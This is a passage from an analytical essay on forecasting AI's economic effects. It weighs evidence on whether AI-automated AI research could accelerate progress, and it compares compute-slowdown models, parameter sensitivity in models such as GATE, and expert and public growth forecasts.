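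The elasticities can change as AI improves, so an acceleration may stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total computing power from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on the same process adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt. Human judgement, computing power for experiments and high-quality data could also become scarce and limit progress.

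They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become very good at speeding up a training program, where a computer can check the result, and remain mediocre at running a clinic. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching rise in the affected share.

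### Is the loop strong enough today?

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, experiments and AI models all add to one quantity of research effort. The condition then becomes a product:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They use the ECI for the last term. Across AI models, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute adds about 6.5 points, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

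They cannot measure the middle term, so they solve for the value it would need. If efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep the growth rate constant, and AI's 4.5-point gain must produce that doubling. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5 = 0.15, as a logarithmic rate). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

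Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In the document published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own gain from using Claude at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16 = 0.087 per point. The gain would have had to be almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

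The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers' time is also just one input to research. If labour is a third of research spending, roughly its share in one estimate of model training costs, making it four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

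However, the current figure may be higher than 9 percent, which is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the current figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

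The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. In the table, research effort triples every year and only the rate of algorithmic progress varies.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold, as in the paper | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

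The ECI alone does not show which row is right. The index rises 14 to 15 points a year. At 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, that means effective compute grows about ninefold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for a little over twofold growth, and the threshold is about 20 percent. If training compute has hardly grown since 2024, algorithms account for nearly all of the ninefold growth, and the threshold is about 8 percent. The 9 percent estimate could therefore be above or below the threshold. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold.

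A separate calculation supports the view that the loop is still weak. In the paper's model, the response of effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. For the response to reach 0.15, AI companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running models. No company publishes that share, but the authors think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

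### What developers report about their own research

AI companies publish their own measures of how much AI speeds up their work, based on staff opinions and internal records that outsiders mostly cannot check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, versus 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

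Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since longer code can be worse. But even if research effort had risen eightfold along with the code, the increase over the same 16 ECI points would be 13 percent per point, still below 15 percent.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less, so the increase reflects both how recently OpenAI began to rely on these tools and how quickly their use has grown. The figure doesn't measure how much OpenAI benefits from the tools.

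The most systematic measure comes from Anthropic, which divided its own model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Anthropic has published totals but not the list of categories or their individual ratings, so other researchers cannot use this measure to calculate the share of research tasks that AI can do.

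Evidence from outside the companies is more mixed. METR's 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In a later METR test, AI agents tried to shorten the training time of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent.

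METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's internal data estimates that capability scores now rise 1.9 times as fast as before. This measures results instead of effort, which is closer to what an economist needs. However, Anthropic also added staff and computing power over the period, so the faster growth does not show how much AI contributed.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that treating research effort as a single quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students would add up to one of the best AI researchers in the world. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one. He instead models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit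 of computing power.

Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if AI both becomes more efficient and learns new tasks fast enough. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would hold research back, and if it only learned more tasks, developers would have to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must exceed one for progress to accelerate.

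The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff, both in logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison as the conventional way to judge whether automated research would lead to runaway progress, and argues that limits on parallel work could delay that outcome. The ratio is nearly the same as the return of one in the ECI calculation.

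The capability return uses METR's time horizon:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The natural logarithm of the time horizon grows by 1.93 a year, which corresponds to the 131-day doubling time since 2023. About 46 percent of that growth comes from better software and the rest from more compute. The value 1.31 describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. It implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The value 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes from GATE.

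He drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else.

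| Return | Central value | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Small choices of method can put the efficiency return above or below the threshold. Its growth rate of 0.92 is the average of four estimates, including one of 0.09 for algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale. Leaving that estimate out raises the return to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input lowers it to about 0.8. The capability return seems more likely to exceed the threshold, but the 1.31 used to calculate it is based on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks of one hour or more, that figure falls to 0.52 and the return falls to about 1.4.

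A return just above one would also accelerate growth only slowly. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by about 5 percent. Published returns to software research range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and at 1.89 each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 85 percent.

Tadepalli's 49 percent and Cunningham and colleagues' "not currently strong enough" conflict less than they appear to. His condition describes the path of research once AI does nearly all of it, while theirs describes the strength of the loop at today's level of AI, so progress could fail their test now and pass his later. Neither calculation rules out compute for experiments holding research back. Tadepalli's model leaves out this compute, and Cunningham and colleagues had too little evidence to say how well AI labour can replace it.

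### Feedback through the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two more sources of feedback. Progress in one field of research can help another, and higher output can pay for more research. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly progress of software research by 0.9 percent and that of chip research by 0.2 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the progress of chip research by 0.9 percent and that of software research by 0.2 percent. Neither field would accelerate alone, but when both improve by 1 percent, the progress of each rises by 1.1 percent and both accelerate.

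In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Because the simulation assumes fully automated software research, it does not conflict with the finding that today's partial automation is too weak to cause such growth. It suggests that a rate that looks steady before full automation could change soon afterwards.

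There is little data on the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration because it works more slowly and requires five more elasticities. In a survey they cite of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. But the loop already operates within AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips.

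### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine the opposite risk. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments. Researchers, human or artificial, are not the limiting input, so the model rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. The growth of the time horizon splits into two parts:

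growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The elasticity e is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1 percent. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. Adding human researchers would reduce that cut to about 45 percent.

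The authors estimated e by comparing AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They found a value of about 0.45, which means that tenfold more compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the 30 data points fairly well over four orders of magnitude, though the data flattened somewhat at the top.

Rearranging the equation gives the rate of algorithmic progress as the growth of the horizon divided by e, minus the growth of training compute. This rate is 1.27 a year in logarithms, or about 3.5-fold. The estimate has an advantage over those based on pre-training loss, because the horizon also reflects post-training. But its 95 percent interval runs from 0.67 to 3.61, or from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, and it relies on an elasticity from only two model families.

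For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent success it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

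When the authors allowed e to fall as compute rises, to reflect the flattening in the data, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent success rose from two years to seven.

Later measurements have weakened this forecast. The model starts from a steady seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2025, but METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is about 89 days, less than half its average of 196 days since 2019. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from about 4.5-fold to about 27-fold a year, and no estimate shows that. Either other inputs, such as better data and AI's help with research, have become more important, or the faster recent trend partly reflects METR's choice of tasks.

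A slowdown delays a milestone only if it starts before the milestone is reached. According to news reports of METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra can already finish a working week's task and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If so, a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027, and a slowdown in 2028 would not delay it.

### Using one rate when the rate may change

The table starts with training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year. It shows what happens to effective compute if one of these rates changes immediately and stays at its new value. Halving or doubling a rate means halving or doubling its logarithm, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth, and doubling threefold growth gives ninefold growth.

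| Case | Compute a year | Algorithms a year | Effective compute over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates stay constant | 4-fold | 3-fold | 249,000-fold |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms do not slow | 2-fold | 3-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow in proportion | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 500-fold |
| AI research doubles algorithmic growth | 4-fold | 9-fold | 60 million-fold |

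The second and third rows differ by a factor of about 16. The second assumes that experiments need no extra chips. The third, from Whitfill and colleagues, assumes the other extreme, so the two rows are useful as bounds on a slowdown.

A constant rate is a reasonable approximation for a forecast that ends in 2028, because that is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections and the loop will probably still be too weak to sustain itself. It is hard to defend for a forecast that runs to 2035, because research effort cannot keep tripling through hiring, and whatever replaces hiring is likely to change the rate.

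If progress accelerates, an average rate from the early years can badly underestimate later progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of international agreements to pause AI, assumes that AI makes research on AI ten times as productive between the automation of machine-learning engineering and the point at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Installed compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The transition takes 18 months, and the first half of the distance takes about 15 of them. An economist who extended the average pace of those 15 months would expect the second half to take another 15, but in the model it takes about three. Gan's figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates, and the error would be smaller if AI sped up AI research less.

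In a task-based model, faster algorithmic progress should not translate directly into a faster rise in the share of tasks affected by AI. If AI first speeds up research on tasks whose results a program can check, the affected share will rise sooner in software than in most other work. An economist could use a steeper curve for software jobs and leave the other curves unchanged until data show a change in how those jobs use AI.

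## How much do the results depend on the chosen rate?

A confidence interval for a speed parameter reflects only sampling error, which arises because researchers have data on a limited number of AI models. It doesn't account for the choice of period, even though METR's time horizon doubles every 196 days when the data start in 2019 and every 89 days when they start in 2024. Nor does it account for the choice of measure (training loss or a benchmark score, for example), the mapping from capability to tasks, or the structure of the economic model, such as an assumption that growth rates stay constant.

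### Years until AI can do every task

GATE's training requirement offers a simple way to compare these sources of uncertainty. If growth rates are constant, the time until the largest training run meets the requirement is:

years = log(T / C) / (log c + log a)

T is the training requirement and C is the effective compute of the largest training run today. The yearly growth factors of training compute and algorithmic efficiency are c and a. With GATE's defaults, T is 10^36.5 operations and C is 5 × 10^25, so the gap is 10.8 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve twofold, effective compute grows eightfold, or 0.90 orders of magnitude, and closing the gap takes about 12 years from the start of 2025. (This ignores GATE's investment planner and the help that developers get from extra running compute.)

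The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values.

| What changes | Values | Years from the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 12 |
| Algorithmic progress, sixfold a year | 6-fold | 8 |
| Algorithmic progress, statistical error in one study | 1.8- to 5.3-fold | 8–13 |
| Algorithmic progress, range across methods and errors | 1- to 50-fold | 5–18 |
| Training requirement | 10^33 to 10^41 | 8–17 |
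| Compute growth halves in 2028 | Algorithms unaffected, or slowed in proportion | 16–21 |
| Algorithmic growth doubles in 2028 | 2-fold to 4-fold | 10 |

The third row uses the interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give for their halving time, and the fourth uses the range from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. The fourth row's range is almost three times as wide because it also includes uncertainty about how much capability a given amount of compute adds. More data of the same kind would narrow the third row's interval but might barely change the fourth's.

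An error in a slow rate shifts the projected date by more years than the same proportional error in a fast one. Going from no algorithmic progress to twofold progress brings the date forward by six years, while going from sixfold to twelvefold brings it forward by 1.4. Each extra order of magnitude in the training requirement adds the same 1.1 years at the basic rate, so the eight orders in Epoch AI's range make a difference of about nine years.

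If both inputs are wrong in the same direction, the range is much wider. The lowest requirement with 50-fold algorithmic progress gives 3 years, and the highest requirement with no algorithmic progress gives 25. Both extremes are unlikely, but a table that varies one input at a time does not show them.

Economists also need more than the date of full automation, because growth in 2030 depends on how many tasks AI can do by then. GATE sets that number with the gap fraction, the part of the distance to full automation over which tasks become automatable. Epoch AI allows values from 0.4 to 0.8. The low end reflects the view of some AI researchers that a small increase in compute could take AI from being insignificant to automating half the economy. The table assumes eightfold yearly growth and the maximum help from the compute used to run AI.

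| Gap fraction | Share of tasks AI can do at the start of 2030 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 21% | early 2034 |
| 0.55 (default) | 43% | early 2034 |
| 0.80 | 61% | early 2034 |

All three rows have the same compute growth and training requirement, but the share in 2030 varies threefold. The gap fraction can therefore matter as much as the speed of AI in a forecast that ends in 2030.

### Defaults, ranges, scenarios and beliefs

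GATE has a default value for each parameter, and users can change it within a range or load preset sets of median, 5th-percentile or 95th-percentile values. The chance that every parameter is as low as in the 5th-percentile set is far less than 5 percent. For three independent parameters, it would be 1 in 8,000.

Readers can also learn little about the evidence from some of the ranges. Epoch AI allows θ, the constant in the equation for software progress, to lie anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000, with a default of 0.0307. With the other defaults unchanged, the lowest value makes software efficiency grow about 2 percent a year at the start, while the highest multiplies the default growth rate by more than 30,000. The range is so wide because θ makes sense only in combination with the exponents in the same equation and has to change whenever a user changes them. Other limits reflect what the program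 can solve. For example, Epoch AI advises users to keep the gap fraction inside its range partly because lower values can make automation jump too abruptly for the program to handle.

Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without probabilities and provide an online tool where readers can enter their own values. This avoids false precision but leaves readers to decide which scenario to plan for. Tadepalli's random draws produce a percentage, but it applies only to AI research and the ranges he chose.

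Korinek and colleagues take another approach for the labour market, choosing parameters so that the simulation matches observed data. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took a job outside those occupations, and 11 percent of job-finders from other occupations moved into cognitive ones. The model reproduces this pattern if a search outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as a search within it. Matching data can supply this starting value for normal times, but no data exist on mass displacement by AI, so the paper assumes 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

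In GATE's uncertainty add-on, the model's planner doesn't know how far automation will go. By default, the planner starts with five possible automation curves and a probability for each. The curves are identical until they level off, and some level off below 100 percent. At each date, the planner chooses the investment with the best expected result.

Suppose the curves stop at 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of tasks, and the planner gives each a probability of 20 percent. These probabilities stay the same until automation passes 30 percent, when the planner discards the first curve and gives the other four 25 percent each. After 50 percent, the remaining three have 33 percent each, and after 90 percent only the true curve, which reaches 100 percent, is left. Caution therefore reduces investment early on, when most of the curves still imply a limited payoff.

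This add-on covers uncertainty about how far automation will go but not how fast, because the planner knows the training requirement and the gap fraction from the start. Epoch AI excludes curves with a different early path because the planner, who sees exactly what share of tasks AI can do with a given amount of compute, would rule them out at the first observation. Real investors have only surveys and benchmarks, so they can still disagree about the affected share today.

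### When other parameters matter more than speed

Testing a wide range for one parameter shows how much that parameter matters, but not whether an untested one matters more. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, tested several kinds of parameter in one model. Their general-equilibrium model of Australia, in which prices, wages and production in every industry adjust to one another, has 45 industries and 97 occupations. It describes the economy after generative AI has matured, which they take to be roughly two decades away.

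In the model, firms can do each task with people alone, with people helped by AI, or with AI and equipment alone. AI's productivity varies by task, and firms choose the cheapest method for each. In the main simulation, people use AI on 46.7 percent of the work that labour did before, and machines take over 9.1 percent. GDP rises by 29.8 percent, but household consumption rises by only 16.2 percent because the economy must spend more on equipment.

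The result depends most on the spread of productivity gains across tasks. Lennox and Dixon draw the gains from a Fréchet distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. A parameter α sets how quickly the tail thins out. A gain twice as large is about 8 times as rare when α is 3, about 32 times as rare when α is 5 (the main case), and about 128 times as rare when α is 7.

Lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the GDP gain. Across all nine alternative simulations, the gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent. Raising the elasticities of substitution between tasks and between inputs from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points.

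The share of tasks done with AI explains little of this, since it rises from 49 to 60 percent as α falls from 7 to 3. Most of the difference comes from the size of the largest gains. The spread of gains across tasks matters because firms can ignore AI where it doesn't help. If AI would save 0.2 in logarithms on every task, the average gain is 0.2. If it would save 0.6 on half the tasks and lose 0.2 on the others, the average is still 0.2, but firms would use it only on the first half and gain 0.3 on average across all tasks. An economist who puts the average of a few trials into a task-based formula leaves out this effect.

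The finding about elasticities may not carry over to models of near-complete automation. In Lennox and Dixon's main case, people still do 44 percent of the work without AI and take part in another 47 percent. When only a few tasks still need people, the results depend much more on how easily other tasks can substitute for them, as in GATE. Lennox and Dixon's study also doesn't specify how quickly the gain arrives, so its 29.8 percent could be about 1.3 percent a year over twenty years or 0.9 percent a year over thirty.

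Which parameter matters most also depends on the outcome. Korinek and colleagues reran their scenarios with different elasticities of capital supply, which measure how much the capital stock grows when the return on capital rises by 1 percent. Their standard value is 3.

| Above the path without AI in 2030 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, substantial scenario | 6.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
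| GDP, extreme scenario | 21.3% | 32.4% | 43.3% |
| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |

For GDP, the choice of scenario matters more than the elasticity. For wages, the elasticity decides whether the average worker gains or loses, because when capital is scarce, its owners keep more of the benefit. A study that varied only the speed of AI would miss this effect on wages. The chosen elasticity is 3, higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, on the grounds that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it worldwide.

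### What experts and the public expect

Some researchers ask people for forecasts instead of choosing rates themselves. From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with highly accurate records and 401 members of the US public. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), respondents forecast the US economy 5 and 25 years ahead and chose among three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant.

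The economists surveyed gave, on average, a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. But the working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, finds that the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expects GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

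Survey respondents also made forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the institute's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent a year for 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, and a labour force participation rate of 55 percent, which means roughly 10 million fewer jobs.

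The respondents were told to assume rapid AI progress and still forecast growth only one percentage point faster. If growth ran at 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent for 25 years, the economy would be 27 percent larger at the end. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI makes it 32 percent larger by 2030. A faster doubling time for AI capabilities would therefore not persuade these experts of GATE's view, because they doubt that capable AI would quickly raise output.

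Korinek and colleagues asked the public about inputs to the model instead of outcomes. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Each person answered questions about either 2027 or 2030, and the model uses only the answers about 2030. The survey asked when AI will match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people will use AI, how much time it saves, whether it will work on its own, and how long displaced workers will take to find a job in a new occupation.

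| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.44 | 0.20–0.59 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion share | 0.40 | 0.22–0.61 | 0.40 |
| Gain per task | 0.44 | 0.09–1.02 | 0.45 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 0.47 | 0.25–0.65 | 0.75 |

The paper runs the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. In the median result for 2030, GDP is 8.6 percent above its path without AI and growing 5.3 percent a year. For the middle half of these people, the gain in GDP ranges from 3 to 19 percent. The paper concludes that public expectations are close to the substantial scenario. This is partly because the model takes the parameters that the survey didn't cover, such as the elasticity of capital supply, from that scenario.

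The median affected share is well above the scenario's 0.30, but it depends on how the authors calculate it from the answers. They count the tasks that a person expects AI to do by 2030, divide by the eight tasks on the list, and multiply by 0.95 and by 0.62, the share of pay that goes to cognitive work. Six tasks out of eight gives 0.44. If the list had two more tasks that the person did not expect AI to do, the result would be 0.35.

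When asked about their own jobs, cognitive workers expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their working hours by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent would reduce the affected share from 0.44 to about 0.17. In the simple product formula, with the other median answers unchanged, the TFP gain would fall from 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent.

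The two surveys also produced different growth rates. When the institute asked people for a growth rate, the median member of the public said 2.5 percent. When Korinek and colleagues asked for inputs and calculated the growth rate themselves, they got 5.3 percent for the year to 2030. The surveys used different samples, and opinions may have changed in the five months or more between them. But respondents in the second survey never saw the growth rate their answers implied, and many might have revised those answers if they had.

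### Why forecasts run from 0.07 to 20 points

The next table converts published estimates into extra growth per year. The conversions are approximate because some studies forecast TFP and others GDP, and some give an average over many years and others a single year. The table includes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that Korinek and colleagues cite, and later OECD estimates as Lennox and Dixon report them.

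| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Period | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | Ten years | AI does under 5 percent of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 0.1–0.2 at its peak (TFP) | To 2055 | Slow adoption |
| OECD, US and UK | 0.4–1.3 (productivity) | Ten years | Speed of adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (TFP), range 0.07–1.24 | Ten years | AI does 30 percent of tasks |
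| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, median | 0.5–0.8 (GDP) | 2.5 percent a year | Direct judgement |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, rapid progress | 1.5–1.8 (GDP) | By 2050 | Judgement, given very capable AI |
| Lennox and Dixon | 1.3 (GDP, Australia) | About 20 years | Wide spread of gains, more capital |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.5 (labour productivity) | Yearly rate | AI useful across many occupations |
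| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | 0.4, 3.4 and 13.4 (GDP) | Year to 2030 | Shares in 2030, more capital |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI like computers | about 7.6 (GDP) | 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
| Epoch AI's GATE, default | about 20 (world GDP) | 2027 | Planner's investment, all work automatable |

The extreme scenario's 13.4 points are about 200 times Acemoglu's 0.07. Four factors, multiplied together, roughly account for this gap. The TFP gain is 20 times as large, because it is the product of the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task, each of which is 2.5 to 3 times as large. Extra capital makes the GDP gain 2.4 times the TFP gain. The gain arrives within about three and a half years instead of ten, which multiplies the yearly figure by 2.9. Growth in the final year is about 1.4 times the average for the period.

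No single input in that calculation is unusually high, since a diffusion share of 0.60 is only 2.6 times Acemoglu's 0.23. The forecasts diverge because optimistic authors tend to choose higher values for several inputs at once. Agreeing on one input, such as how quickly firms adopt AI, would therefore narrow the range of forecasts much less than agreeing on all of them.

GATE differs from the task-based models in structure as well as inputs. Its automated share can reach 100 percent and includes physical work, while the affected share in Korinek and colleagues cannot exceed 62 percent. GATE's planner can also direct a large part of world output to chips as soon as that looks worthwhile. Acemoglu's formula cannot produce 20 points a year with any value for algorithmic progress, because its labour share alone limits the gain from a fixed list of tasks.

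### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI capabilities have grown faster than simple extrapolation predicted. Whitfill and colleagues started in 2025 from a steady seven-month doubling, which would bring METR's 50 percent time horizon to a working week in about 2028. If the news reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, it reached that horizon more than a year early, although the comparison isn't exact because METR has since changed its tasks.

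Fast economic forecasts have a weaker record so far. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than a hundred times the model's starting value of $200 billion for yearly spending on AI computing. This is evidence against the planner as a description of how companies invest, but not against every equation in the model. Jones and Tonetti's fast case also starts with growth well above the US economy's 2.4 percent in 2025.

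An accurate forecast of AI capabilities is little evidence that a forecast of their economic effects will be accurate. Someone who correctly predicted every METR horizon would still need to know which jobs consist of such tasks, how often firms use AI for them, and how much checking the results takes. OpenAI's agents improved much faster on METR-style benchmarks than at the 80 percent success level on tasks from its own staff. An economist who had mapped the benchmark trend directly to the affected share would have misjudged the economic effects despite predicting AI progress correctly.

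It will take time to tell from GDP data which of the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues is closest to reality, because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. By the start of 2028, on the paper's curves, AI will have raised TFP by about 0.4 percent in the modest scenario, 0.9 percent in the substantial one and 2.7 percent in the extreme one. The modest and substantial scenarios differ by about 0.3 points of growth a year from mid-2026, too little to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

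Differences in the inputs should be visible sooner. By the same date, the diffusion share would be 14, 19 or 25 percent, depending on the chosen rate. A survey could distinguish these if it asked people how much of their work they do with AI, rather than whether their firm uses AI at all.
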